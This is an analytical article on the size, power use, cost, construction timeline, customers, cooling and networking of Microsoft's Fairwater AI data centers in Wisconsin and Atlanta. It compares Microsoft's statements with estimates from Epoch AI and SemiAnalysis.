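# The scale of Microsoft's Fairwater AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta

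## What Fairwater is and what Microsoft has said about its size

Fairwater is Microsoft's design for very large data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The name also refers to the sites built to that design. Microsoft announced the first site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in September 2025 and the second, in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta, in November 2025. It says they hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips but has not published an exact count.

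A conventional cloud data center runs many small, unrelated jobs, such as websites and email. Microsoft built Fairwater to run a few very large jobs, and all the chips at a site may work on a single AI model. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood divides each site into three parts: a two-story building for the AI chips, a separate air-cooled building for storage and ordinary processors, and a cooling plant. The second story shortens the cables, which matters because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and distance slows them down. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, explained in Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* that the equipment connects to other equipment above and below it as well as beside it.

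*Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip and data-center research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the Georgia site as a "sister" of the Wisconsin facility, but with a different cooling system.

### Chips, racks and megawatts

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Fairwater uses GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which come in modules. A GB200 module joins one ordinary processor to two Blackwell GPUs, and the GB300 is its successor. People often say "GB200" when they mean a single GPU, so 200,000 GB200s could mean 200,000 GPUs or 400,000. The smaller number is probably right, because Guthrie wrote of "NVIDIA GPUs" where Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote of "GB200s" for the same site on the same day, and Guthrie later used the phrase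 "GB200 and GB300 GPUs".

An NVL72 rack is a cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs wired closely enough to act as one accelerator. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, Guthrie's post on the Atlanta site, puts the power of a rack at about 140 kilowatts.

Two other measures come from the research group Epoch AI rather than from Microsoft's announcements. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. Blackwell GPUs are faster than H100s, so a site's capacity in H100e exceeds its GPU count. Epoch AI also estimates IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead. An unlabeled figure in megawatts may refer to either.

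### The announcements

Three Microsoft executives presented the Wisconsin site on September 18, 2025. Guthrie said it covers 315 acres and has three buildings totaling 1.2 million square feet. The 315 acres probably include land for a second Fairwater, since Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* lists 214 acres for the first and 115 for the second. Guthrie described a single network "interconnecting hundreds of thousands of the latest NVIDIA GPUs" and promised "10X the performance of the world's fastest supercomputer today". Nadella's post on X, quoted in Fabbro's *Nadella Announces 'Most Powerful AI Data Center' in Wisconsin* (2025), used nearly the same words. In Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*, company president Brad Smith made the slightly different claim of "ten times the performance of today's fastest supercomputers", in the plural. None of the three said how they had measured performance. Smith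 put the cost of the first data center at $3.3 billion and pledged another $4 billion over three years for a second "of similar size and scale".

According to Lockwood, Guthrie had already used the phrase "hundreds of thousands" about GB200s before September, in a talk at Microsoft's Build conference that May.

Microsoft announced the Atlanta site on November 12, 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the site had been operating since October, which means it started before the Wisconsin site, though Microsoft had announced Wisconsin first. A private long-distance fiber network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN, connects the two sites. Microsoft describes them together as an "AI superfactory", meaning several sites that can share one training job.

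Microsoft's wording about size became looser in November. Guthrie wrote that the network inside a Fairwater "can integrate" hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and the companion article on Atlanta described racks that "can scale to" that number. Both phrases describe what the design allows. Elsewhere in the same article, Microsoft wrote that each Fairwater contains hundreds of thousands of interconnected GPUs, and an infographic has "hundreds of thousands of GPUs per region", where a region may hold more than one Fairwater. It is unclear from these texts whether the first Atlanta building held 200,000 GPUs on the day of the announcement or Microsoft expected the whole campus to reach that number later. The difference matters because Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put a single building at a little over 150,000.

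On April 16, 2026, Nadella wrote on X, "Our Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin is going live, ahead of schedule" (reproduced in Longport, 2026). He used the future tense for the hardware, writing that the site "will bring together" hundreds of thousands of GB200s. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft's $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* noted that Microsoft had not clarified whether the site was already running any work.

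On June 23, Microsoft (2026) announced that construction was complete and the facility was "fully operational", following "startup activities" in April. Smith now called Wisconsin "home to the world's most powerful supercomputer". The release omits the number of GPUs and the tenfold comparison from September 2025.

Both campuses are still growing. In November 2025, Guthrie said another Fairwater was under construction near the first in Georgia, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) dates the opening of a second pair of buildings there to June 2026. In Wisconsin, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026) reports that Microsoft had begun its second facility by the time the first was finished, and that the village board had approved up to 15 more data centers. By October, village planners had backed a revision that cut the number of buildings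 and put their combined area at over 5.8 million square feet, according to *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026). Any size given for "Fairwater Wisconsin" therefore needs a date and a note of whether it covers one facility or the whole campus.

### What Microsoft withholds

Microsoft deliberately withholds the GPU count. In November 2025 Nadella and Guthrie gave a tour of the Atlanta building to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis (transcript in Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*). Guthrie showed them a section of the building, called a cell, that did not have servers yet. When Dylan Patel asked how many racks a cell holds, Guthrie replied, "We don't necessarily share that per se." He said he could not tell them how many cells the building has either.

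The number of racks per cell and the number of cells are sensitive because the other figure needed to calculate the building's GPU count, 72 GPUs per rack, is public. Multiplying the three gives the total. Microsoft has also published the power of a row of racks, 1,360 kilowatts. At 140 kilowatts per rack, a row holds nine or ten racks, or roughly 650 to 720 GPUs if every rack is full. Estimating the building's total this way would require only the number of rows, which is not public.

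Microsoft has given no absolute performance figure for a whole site either, and its comparisons use different baselines. On the tour, Guthrie called the Atlanta building "effectively" a tenfold increase over what OpenAI's model GPT-5 was trained with, which is a different claim from ten times the fastest supercomputer. The only specific performance figure in the September announcement, 865,000 tokens (small units of text) per second, is Guthrie's figure for a single rack. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils 'World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter,' President Brad Smith Says* applied it to the entire cluster, which understates the site's performance by a factor of thousands if Microsoft's description of its size is roughly right.

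Microsoft disclosed even less about the Atlanta site. It declined to give the site's cost or electricity use, Herrera (2025) reported in *The Wall Street Journal*, and said only that the whole Fairwater network would be "multigigawatts". It also declined to say where in Fayetteville the building stands. Reporters identified a likely location through an open records request, which showed that the only suitable site with an occupancy permit was on a 615-acre campus that the developer QTS is building, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). QTS does not disclose its customers, but Epoch AI and Eliahou Ontiveros et al. both identify QTS as the builder and Microsoft as the occupant.

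### The construction timeline and the dispute over its speed

Measured against Microsoft's September 2025 promise, the Wisconsin site was on time at best and more likely a few months late, rather than "ahead of schedule". Smith wrote that month that Microsoft was on track to finish construction and bring the data center online "in early 2026". Satellite images from late January 2026 show a building that looks complete, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) judged from the company's announcements that it was not yet fully operational. The data center started up in mid-April, which stretches "early 2026", and reached full operation in late June, which is outside it on any ordinary reading.

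There was an older schedule, however. Epoch AI quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who said in March 2025 that the first phase was "fully on track", under a plan to complete the southern buildings and begin preparing for operations by late 2026. The first facility beat that date comfortably. Microsoft has not said which schedule it meant, but the claim would be true of the first facility under this one. The second facility would look late, since Microsoft now gives 2028 for its completion. Epoch AI uses the same plan as evidence about the second facility, which it expects to be operational in February 2027.

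Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis criticize the total time the project took rather than the last few months. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing in Wisconsin to July 2023, 33 months before Nadella's post. In its release, Microsoft counts from the public announcement in May 2024, which makes the project look almost a year shorter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues compare the Wisconsin project with one in Abilene, Texas, where the cloud company Oracle broke ground in May 2024 and began operations 16 months later, in September 2025. They believe Microsoft had been planning a $100 billion cluster for OpenAI under the name "Stargate" and meant to put it in Wisconsin. The contract went to Oracle and Abilene instead. In their view, Microsoft's "slow execution played a key role", along with poor planning of the Wisconsin expansion, for which they did not expect full transmission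 capacity before mid-2027.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft because the Wisconsin date is for a whole facility, whereas Abilene had opened in September 2025 but was far from finished. SemiAnalysis expected Abilene to pass one gigawatt only around the middle of 2026. Still, a customer who needs computing power quickly cares about when the first useful part arrives, and Oracle was plainly faster by that measure. Microsoft was also slow in Atlanta, where Epoch AI dates land clearing to April 2023 and the first operational buildings to October 2025, 30 months later.

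It is harder to establish that Microsoft lost the OpenAI contract because it was slow. That claim rests on the analysts' reading of a private negotiation, and they concede that Microsoft partly chose to let the contract go. OpenAI would have come to supply close to half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at lower margins than Azure usually earned.

When Dylan Patel, interviewing Nadella with Dwarkesh Patel, raised the loss of business, Nadella said it had been entirely a choice. He saw no sense in Microsoft becoming "a hoster for one model company". He wanted a spread of customers and locations, and he did not want to fill several gigawatts with one generation of chips just before Nvidia released the next. He defended Microsoft's speed by citing Atlanta, where it took about 90 days from taking delivery of the machines to putting "a real workload" on them. That interval covers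 only the fitting-out at the end of a project and doesn't explain the years of construction before it. The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft may have built slowly and also been content to let some of the business go.

### Who uses the sites

All the sources name OpenAI as a user, but they disagree on whether it is the only one. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the Wisconsin site as "fully dedicated to OpenAI" and the Georgia site as "again for OpenAI". On the same day, Herrera reported that OpenAI was one of Fairwater's largest customers, and that the Atlanta site would also serve the French developer Mistral AI, Elon Musk's xAI and the training of Microsoft's own models. SiliconANGLE (2025) and Investing.com's *Microsoft builds AI super factory in Atlanta* (2025) named the same users, but Investing.com was summarizing the *Journal* and SiliconANGLE follows it closely,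 so they add little confirmation.

In its November article, Microsoft lists the network's users as OpenAI, the Microsoft AI Superintelligence Team (an in-house research group), the company's Copilot assistants and "other leading AI workloads". This last category could include Mistral and xAI. The list covers the whole network and doesn't match users to particular sites.

OpenAI seems unlikely to be the only user of the Atlanta site, since Microsoft counts its own teams among the network's users and Herrera names outside customers for that site. Nothing directly contradicts SemiAnalysis's statement about Wisconsin, but SemiAnalysis made it five months before the site went live, when it could only describe a plan. Nadella also said on the Atlanta tour that these buildings would serve different kinds of work over their lives. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed OpenAI and Microsoft each as a "likely"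 user of the Wisconsin site.

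## How many chips the sites hold and how much power they need

Microsoft does not disclose how many GPUs each building holds, but the building's electricity supply limits how many it can run, so the number can be estimated from power. A rack of 72 GPUs uses 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per GPU. A building that delivers 300 megawatts to such racks can run about 2,140 of them, or 154,000 GPUs.

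Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each two-story GPU building, in Wisconsin and in Georgia, uses about 300 megawatts and holds "over 150k" GPUs. They estimate another 48 megawatts for the storage building, so a complete Fairwater needs about 348 megawatts. Their GPU count matches the division above, which doesn't include power for the network switches and management computers outside the racks. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for that equipment, for a total of about 2.09 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 300 megawatts would support about 144,000 GPUs.

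### Epoch AI's method and figures

Epoch AI usually estimates the number of chips in a data center from its cooling equipment, according to its *Methodology*. Its researchers use satellite images to identify the type of equipment and count the units and their fans. They convert these into cooling capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, and from that they estimate IT power. They then infer which chips the owner was probably installing at the time and divide the IT power by the power each chip needs. They also use permits, company statements and drone footage as evidence.

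The group estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. It made one of its larger errors at Fairwater Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled equipment for evaporative cooling towers. Its model gave a figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which the group recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

In July 2026, Epoch AI put Fairwater Wisconsin at 369 megawatts of IT power and 446,000 H100 equivalents, and Fairwater Atlanta at 636 megawatts and 769,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's directory still listed the same Atlanta figures at the end of November.

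The number of GPUs is the H100e figure divided by the speed of a Blackwell GPU relative to an H100. Nvidia rates the Blackwell GPUs in these racks at about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, a ratio of about 2.53. Wisconsin therefore has about 176,000 GPUs and Atlanta about 304,000. Dividing Epoch AI's IT power by 2.09 kilowatts per GPU gives almost the same numbers. This confirms only the conversion, because Epoch AI calculated its estimate of computing capacity from the power.

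The Wisconsin GPU count may be somewhat high because it may include power used by the storage building. Lockwood gives the first facility's power as 450 megawatts, and dividing that by a plausible cooling overhead of 1.22 gives 369 megawatts. If Epoch AI started from the 450-megawatt total, its figure includes storage. Subtracting the 48 megawatts SemiAnalysis gives for storage would leave enough power for about 154,000 GPUs. Storage could also inflate the Atlanta count, depending on which cooling equipment Epoch AI included.

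### Testing "hundreds of thousands"

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates converted into GPUs and GB200 modules, which have two GPUs each. The Atlanta buildings come in pairs, and each pair is probably one Fairwater, made up of a GPU building and its storage building.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | GPUs | GB200 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, first pair (October 2025) | 321 | 388,000 | 154,000 | 77,000 |
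| Atlanta, both pairs (June 2026) | 636 | 769,000 | 304,000 | 152,000 |
| Wisconsin, first facility | 369 | 446,000 | 176,000 | 88,000 |
| Both sites | 1,005 | 1,215,000 | 480,000 | 240,000 |

If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, a single Fairwater probably falls short. The Atlanta site has met that threshold since June 2026, but probably did not when Microsoft announced it in November 2025. The two sites together comfortably exceed it. If modules are counted, only the combined total passes 200,000.

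Microsoft's own power figure makes it unlikely that the Wisconsin site holds 200,000 GPUs, though Epoch AI's margin of error allows for that many. The company said the first phase would need at most 400 megawatts, according to FOX6's *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter*. That would run about 206,000 GPUs if all of it went to GPU racks and none to cooling, storage or networking. With a normal allowance for cooling, the number is closer to 170,000, before subtracting the storage building's power.

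An operator can run more GPUs on the same amount of power by limiting how much each one draws. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a limit of 1,020 watts per GPU, chosen to fit the power budget of GB200 racks. The GPUs' rated maximum is 1,200 watts. A similar limit might raise Epoch AI's GPU count for Wisconsin by a tenth, to a little under 200,000. Microsoft has not said whether it limits GPU power this way at Fairwater.

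### Forecasts for the Wisconsin campus

Epoch AI has lowered its forecast of the full Wisconsin campus's power by around 11 percent and pushed it back by about eight months. *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts from four buildings by late 2027, and called the estimate more speculative than its others. Epoch AI now projects 2,263 megawatts from eleven buildings by May 2028. The new figure is almost a third lower, but mostly because it counts IT power, while the old one counted facility power, the hub's standard measure at the time according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). At the ratio of 1.3 given there, 3.3 gigawatts of facility power is about 2.5 gigawatts of IT power. The computing forecast fell by a similar amount, from 5 million H100e to 4.5 million.

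The building count rose because Microsoft changed its plans. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis expected two standard Fairwaters and two much larger buildings of more than 600 megawatts each, totaling over 2 gigawatts of IT power. Nadella had given a similar total on Microsoft's October earnings call, saying the Wisconsin site would "scale to two gigawatts alone". By January 2026 the plan was for 15 additional data centers with a combined area of 8.7 million square feet (Torres 2026, *Microsoft’s Mount Pleasant data centers to equal 40 Walmart Supercenters*). Lockwood lists nine buildings of 580,000 square feet and six of 568,000. Epoch AI's eleven buildings are the two Fairwaters plus the nine 580,000-square-foot buildings.

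Even that count is probably out of date, because Casey reported a revised plan in October. The new plan's 5.8 million square feet is an increase only over the group of nine buildings, which totals 5.2 million, so the revision probably covers only that group. The total power may not change, since fewer buildings can each be larger.

Epoch AI's computing forecast also depends heavily on better chips. Epoch expects the first two buildings to provide 889,000 H100e from 737 megawatts, or about 1,200 per megawatt. It expects the other nine to add 3.64 million from 1,526 megawatts, or about 2,400 per megawatt. Newer chips may well deliver that improvement, but if the later buildings were only as efficient as the first two, the campus would reach 2.7 million H100e instead of 4.5 million, about 40 percent less.

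### When the expansion will open

Epoch AI expects the second Wisconsin facility to open in February 2027, much earlier than Microsoft does. It based this date partly on the gap between the start of land clearing at the two buildings. By May 2026, its satellite images showed the second building's main shell almost complete. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the first facility would open in March 2026, only a month before it actually started up.

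Microsoft (2026) gave a more detailed schedule in material for a public meeting in June 2026. It planned to complete three buildings by the middle of 2028 in an area called 3A, which appears to be the second facility. The two dates may describe different events, because Microsoft could start using the GPU building before it finishes the others. Microsoft's date is the safer one for completion of the whole facility. WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC’s plans to add $2B+ in transmission* also has construction continuing until 2028.

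Grid records are less useful for determining the date. Epoch AI cites a plan by MISO, the regional grid operator, for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, but says this does not fully fit its own estimates. Microsoft told FOX6 it might need far less, 900 megawatts, "in a few years", which is about what two 450-megawatt facilities would need. A grid plan shows how much capacity a customer has requested, but the chips may arrive much later.

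The disagreement is larger for the next nine buildings. Epoch AI assumes that construction will take an average of two years from May 2026, so it expects all nine to be operating in May 2028. Microsoft plans to finish the first four buildings in the same area in late 2028 and the rest through 2030. The forecast of 2,263 megawatts is plausible, but its date is probably at least two years too early.

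### Electricity use and the grid

Epoch AI compared the campus's maximum capacity with Los Angeles's average power use, which was 2.4 gigawatts in 2023. Data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI's directory, so a 3.3-gigawatt campus would average 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts, about as much as Los Angeles. The current forecast implies average use of roughly 1.6 to 2.35 gigawatts, slightly below the city's. The facility now operating probably averages between a tenth and a seventh of what Los Angeles uses.

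The first facility's 400 megawatts equals about 7.5 percent of the maximum capacity of the local utility, We Energies, FOX6 reported. WisBusiness reported that the transmission company ATC has proposed or won approval for $2.63 billion to $2.98 billion of power lines and substations for Wisconsin data centers, including Microsoft's.

Who pays for the lines depends partly on whether the data centers use as much power as they requested. Staff at the state's Public Service Commission calculated that We Energies' data center customers would take about ten years to repay the transmission upgrades if they used all their projected demand, and 45 years if they used half. In May 2026, the commission approved a special rate for very large customers, which Microsoft says makes data centers cover the full cost of the infrastructure they need. In July, ATC and We Energies asked for a further agreement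 under which We Energies would pay for all the transmission capacity requested for Microsoft, even if Microsoft used less. We Energies could then recover the cost from Microsoft, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs* (2026).

Microsoft has also signed contracts for 1.45 gigawatts of new solar and battery projects in Wisconsin, most of which will start operating in December 2028 or later. Solar farms reach their rated output only in strong sunlight, so these projects will average far less than 1.45 gigawatts.

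### Cooling and backup power

Air cannot easily cool racks this dense, so Fairwater pipes liquid to metal plates on the chips. The warmed liquid flows to a cooling plant and returns in a closed loop, without evaporating. Microsoft says the first fill in Atlanta took as much water as 20 homes use in a year and should last more than six years.

The two sites cool the liquid differently. Atlanta uses air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines with large fans. In Wisconsin, a central building with two long "fins" holds dry coolers, which pass outside air over the pipes. Lockwood notes that dry cooling serves more than 90 percent of the Wisconsin facility. Outside air cools the rest, with help from evaporating water on days above about 85°F. The Wisconsin site uses 2.8 million gallons of water a year, according to public records cited by FOX6, and Microsoft expects this to reach 8.4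 million.

Atlanta's GPUs have no on-site generators or battery-backed power supplies for blackouts. Guthrie wrote that the local grid is reliable enough to provide "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, while three nines allows almost nine hours. Going without backup power suits training, because a job that saves its progress regularly can restart from the last saved point. It would be less suitable for a service that answers users' questions, unless another site could take over. It also makes the data center's size harder for outsiders to estimate, because they often base their estimates on backup generators.

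### Power swings

Training makes a site's electricity use rise and fall very quickly because all the GPUs calculate at nearly full power, then exchange results at close to idle power, and then start the next step together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem using measurements from a large training job. The paper, by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warns that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. At 1,200 watts each, the 154,000 GPUs in one Fairwater draw about 185 megawatts at full power, so a single job across the building could plausibly cause swings of more than 100 megawatts.

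The timing of the power swings matters as much as their size. In the measured job, most of the variation occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines can resonate at less than one cycle per second, and neighboring generators at roughly 1 to 2.5. A load that varies at the same rate can amplify these oscillations. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove oscillations with a source of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues argue that a large training job could be a stronger source.

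The paper tests the same three remedies that Guthrie lists for Fairwater:

- **Extra work in software.** When GPU activity drops, a program called Firefly runs additional calculations to keep power use up. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it wastes energy, and a fault in it can crash the main job.
- **Limits in the GPU.** A GB200 can hold its power above a set minimum and change it gradually. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Because brief peaks can reach 110 percent, the remaining swing is still at least 20 percent of rated power, too much for a utility that allows only 10 megawatts of variation on a 100-megawatt job.
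- **Energy storage in the rack.** Storage charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they calculate. It wastes little energy and can lower peak demand, but units large enough to handle the start and end of a whole job would be expensive.

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with control of the GPUs, so that storage handles the rapid swings and the GPUs handle startup and shutdown. Software alone may be more practical than they suggest. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that a software smoother completely removed the power pulses from training on a very large cluster. Guthrie did not say how Microsoft divides the work among the three methods at Fairwater.

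### Cost

Microsoft's $3.3 billion figure for the first Wisconsin facility and Epoch AI's $14.0 billion estimate probably cover different things. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. For 369 megawatts, that comes to about $9.6 billion for computing equipment and $4.4 billion for construction, and the construction part alone is close to Microsoft's figure.

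The $3.3 billion is too small to cover the chips as well as the building. Spread over 176,000 GPUs, it comes to less than $19,000 each, even if none of it went to the building, while Epoch AI's rate implies about $54,000 per GPU for servers and networking. Microsoft's total commitment for both Wisconsin facilities also appears too small to include the chips. The Daily Reporter (2025) put it at $7.3 billion, against Epoch AI's $27.9 billion, of which about $8.8 billion would be construction.

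Epoch AI's total is approximate because the company applies the same rate to every data center, regardless of which chips are used or what price the buyer negotiated. In November 2025 its rate was $44 billion per gigawatt, which would have put the cost of the first facility at $16.2 billion.

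## How the chips are connected within a site and between the two sites

A Fairwater GPU has a very fast connection to the other GPUs in its rack, a slower one to the rest of the building and a far slower one to the other site. Engineers therefore try to divide a training job so that the GPUs that exchange the most data are close together.

### The rack and the building

Inside an NVL72 rack, the 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting traffic in both directions. In September 2025, Microsoft gave 1.8 terabytes as the figure for a whole rack, but its figure for a rack of the newer GB300s is 130 terabytes per second, 72 times as much. A GPU can send 7,200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) within its rack, nine times the 800 Gb/s it can send to the rest of the building.

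The building's network has two tiers of Ethernet switches. A first-tier switch passes data directly between the GPUs attached to it. Data for any other GPU goes up to a second-tier switch, then down to the destination GPU's first-tier switch.

Guthrie says the two-story layout's shorter cables improve latency (delay), bandwidth, reliability and cost. The gain in latency is probably small, because light crosses 100 meters of fiber in half a microsecond. By comparison, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports measured latencies of 5.1 microseconds for a tiny message between GB200s that share a first-tier switch and 6.5 microseconds for one that also crosses the second tier.

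Microsoft's September post described "both InfiniBand and Ethernet fabrics", while its November post mentioned only Ethernet. InfiniBand is a rival standard to Ethernet and is common in supercomputers. The posts probably don't conflict, because the September sentence was about Microsoft's GB200 and GB300 systems worldwide, and at least one of its other GB300 clusters uses InfiniBand.

### How many GPUs two tiers can connect

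According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), Fairwater uses the Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) protocol. Araujo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, designed MRC together with a network layout that lets two tiers connect many more chips than usual.

The number of ports on each switch limits how many GPUs a two-tier network can connect. If each switch has *k* ports, a first-tier switch uses half of them for GPUs and half for links to the second tier, so that all its GPUs can send data at full speed at the same time. A second-tier switch uses all *k* ports to connect to *k* first-tier switches. The network can therefore connect *k* × *k*/2 GPUs.

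Today's fastest widely used switches have 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, so a two-tier network can connect only 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs. A third tier raises the limit to 65,536. Araujo and colleagues instead split each GPU's 800 Gb/s link into eight links of 100 Gb/s. The same switch then has 512 ports, and two tiers can connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. Each of a GPU's eight links goes to a separate network, called a plane, and every plane reaches every GPU. This design needs two-thirds of the optical parts and three-fifths of the switches of a three-tier network.

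The limit of 131,072 is about 15 percent below the estimate of 154,000 GPUs per building, and about a third below the 200,000 implied by "hundreds of thousands". There are several ways to explain the gap:

- **The building may hold fewer GPUs than the estimates suggest.** At Epoch AI's 2.09 kilowatts per GPU, 131,072 GPUs would use 274 megawatts, which is close enough to SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 300 megawatts.
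- **The network may not give every GPU full bandwidth across the building.** If each first-tier switch used 301 ports for GPUs and 211 for the second tier, the network could connect 154,000 GPUs. When they all sent data through the second tier at once, each would get 70 percent of its full speed. Reaching 200,000 this way would cut that to about 31 percent.
- **Microsoft may have built several networks side by side.** A GB200 server has four GPUs, and each could connect to a separate network, or "rail". Four rails of 131,072 could hold about 524,000 GPUs. To reach a GPU on another rail, data would first cross to the right rail over NVLink.

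Separate rails seem the most likely way to exceed 131,072. Araujo and colleagues say each server connects to 16 or 32 first-tier switches, depending on whether its links split four or eight ways. The server's four GPUs therefore connect to different first-tier switches, as they would with separate rails, though the second tier could still join those switches.

One cluster in the paper is larger than a simple two-tier network should allow at full bandwidth. Its links split four ways, giving its switches 256 ports, so two tiers should connect at most 32,768 GPUs. OpenAI ran a 50,000-GPU job on it, so its builders must have used rails, reduced bandwidth or some link between smaller clusters.

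Microsoft has not said which method it uses at Fairwater. In November it wrote that the network scales "beyond traditional Clos network limits" (Clos is the name for this kind of tiered design) and connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs "on a single flat network". That is technically possible, but not in a plain two-tier network with full bandwidth and the switches Araujo and colleagues describe. In one part of its September post, Microsoft described only "tens of thousands of GPUs" functioning as one supercomputer.

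Nadella's remark on the Atlanta tour that the building has "like five million network connections" doesn't settle the number of GPUs either. In the eight-plane design, each GPU accounts for eight links to the first tier and eight more to the second, so five million links would imply about 312,000 GPUs. If Nadella was counting both ends of each link, there would be about 156,000, very close to SemiAnalysis's estimate. He may also have been counting something else, such as the NVLink cables.

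### How MRC spreads traffic and survives failures

In synchronous training, where all the GPUs start each step together, a single late transfer can delay them all. Failures also become more common as the network grows, and OpenAI says its training networks have millions of links.

Conventional Ethernet protocols for AI training send all the packets of a transfer along one path so that they arrive in order. Two large transfers may land on the same link and slow each other down while other links are idle. In a test by Araujo and colleagues on 64 GPUs, these collisions generally limited the conventional protocol with one connection per transfer to half the possible speed. They had no large cluster to repeat the comparison on.

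MRC sends successive packets of the same transfer along different paths, typically rotating through 128 to 256 of them across all the planes. The packets arrive out of order, but each carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiver can store it immediately. The receiver also limits how far ahead the sender can run, according to *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026). Without that limit, both ends could run out of memory for tracking missing packets.

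The sender responds differently to congestion and to failure. When a queue builds up in a switch, the switch marks passing packets, the receiver reports the marks, and the sender avoids that path for a while. If the queue overflows, the switch forwards only a packet's header, which prompts the receiver to request another copy. If a packet disappears entirely, the sender assumes the path has failed, stops using it and resends the packet on another path. It then sends test packets along the old path and returns to it if enough of them get through.

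MRC can detect and avoid a failed path within tens of microseconds. OpenAI says a conventional network may take seconds or tens of seconds because its switches must first work out new routes. Araujo and colleagues turned off this rerouting in the switches because it and MRC interfered with each other when both reacted to the same failure. Instead, the sender writes the list of switches a packet will pass through into the packet's address, and the switches forward it using fixed tables.

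### The 75,000-GPU job

The largest job Araujo and colleagues describe used 75,000 GPUs. Operators had to reboot second-tier switches four times during the run. In one case, a switch stayed on but stopped forwarding data, which affected about a quarter of the job's connections and caused the loss of about 580,000 packets. Training slowed briefly, then recovered as the senders switched to other paths. The reboot itself had no effect. OpenAI also reports four such reboots while it was training a recent frontier model for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so this was probably the same job.

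Failures closer to a GPU do more damage because traffic has fewer other routes. During the 50,000-GPU job, a faulty optical part on a first-tier switch repeatedly cut links to three servers in use. The job slowed by about 25 percent for a minute, then returned to full speed. MRC cannot maintain a connection when the optical part on the GPU's own network card fails, because all of that card's links go down together. Araujo and colleagues say such failures are rare.

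It is unclear whether the 75,000-GPU job ran at Fairwater. The paper's table gives the hardware of four clusters but not their locations. Clusters A and B both use GB200s. The 50,000-GPU job ran on A, but the authors don't say which cluster ran the 75,000-GPU job. OpenAI uses MRC at both Fairwater and Abilene, so the job could have run at either site. In *From Transport to Collectives*, a Microsoft presentation, Jose (2026) credits OpenAI for the Cluster A measurements, but that doesn't identify the site.

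If the job ran at Fairwater, it almost certainly ran in Atlanta, because the Wisconsin site started up only weeks before the paper came out in May 2026. It would have used about half of one GPU building. The job is good evidence that MRC works at a very large scale, but not that anyone has trained a model on a whole Fairwater site.

### The AI WAN

The two sites are about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a round trip takes at least about 11 milliseconds, roughly 800 times as long as a round trip within a building. An indirect cable route would make the trip longer. Adding fiber lets the link carry more data but doesn't reduce this delay.

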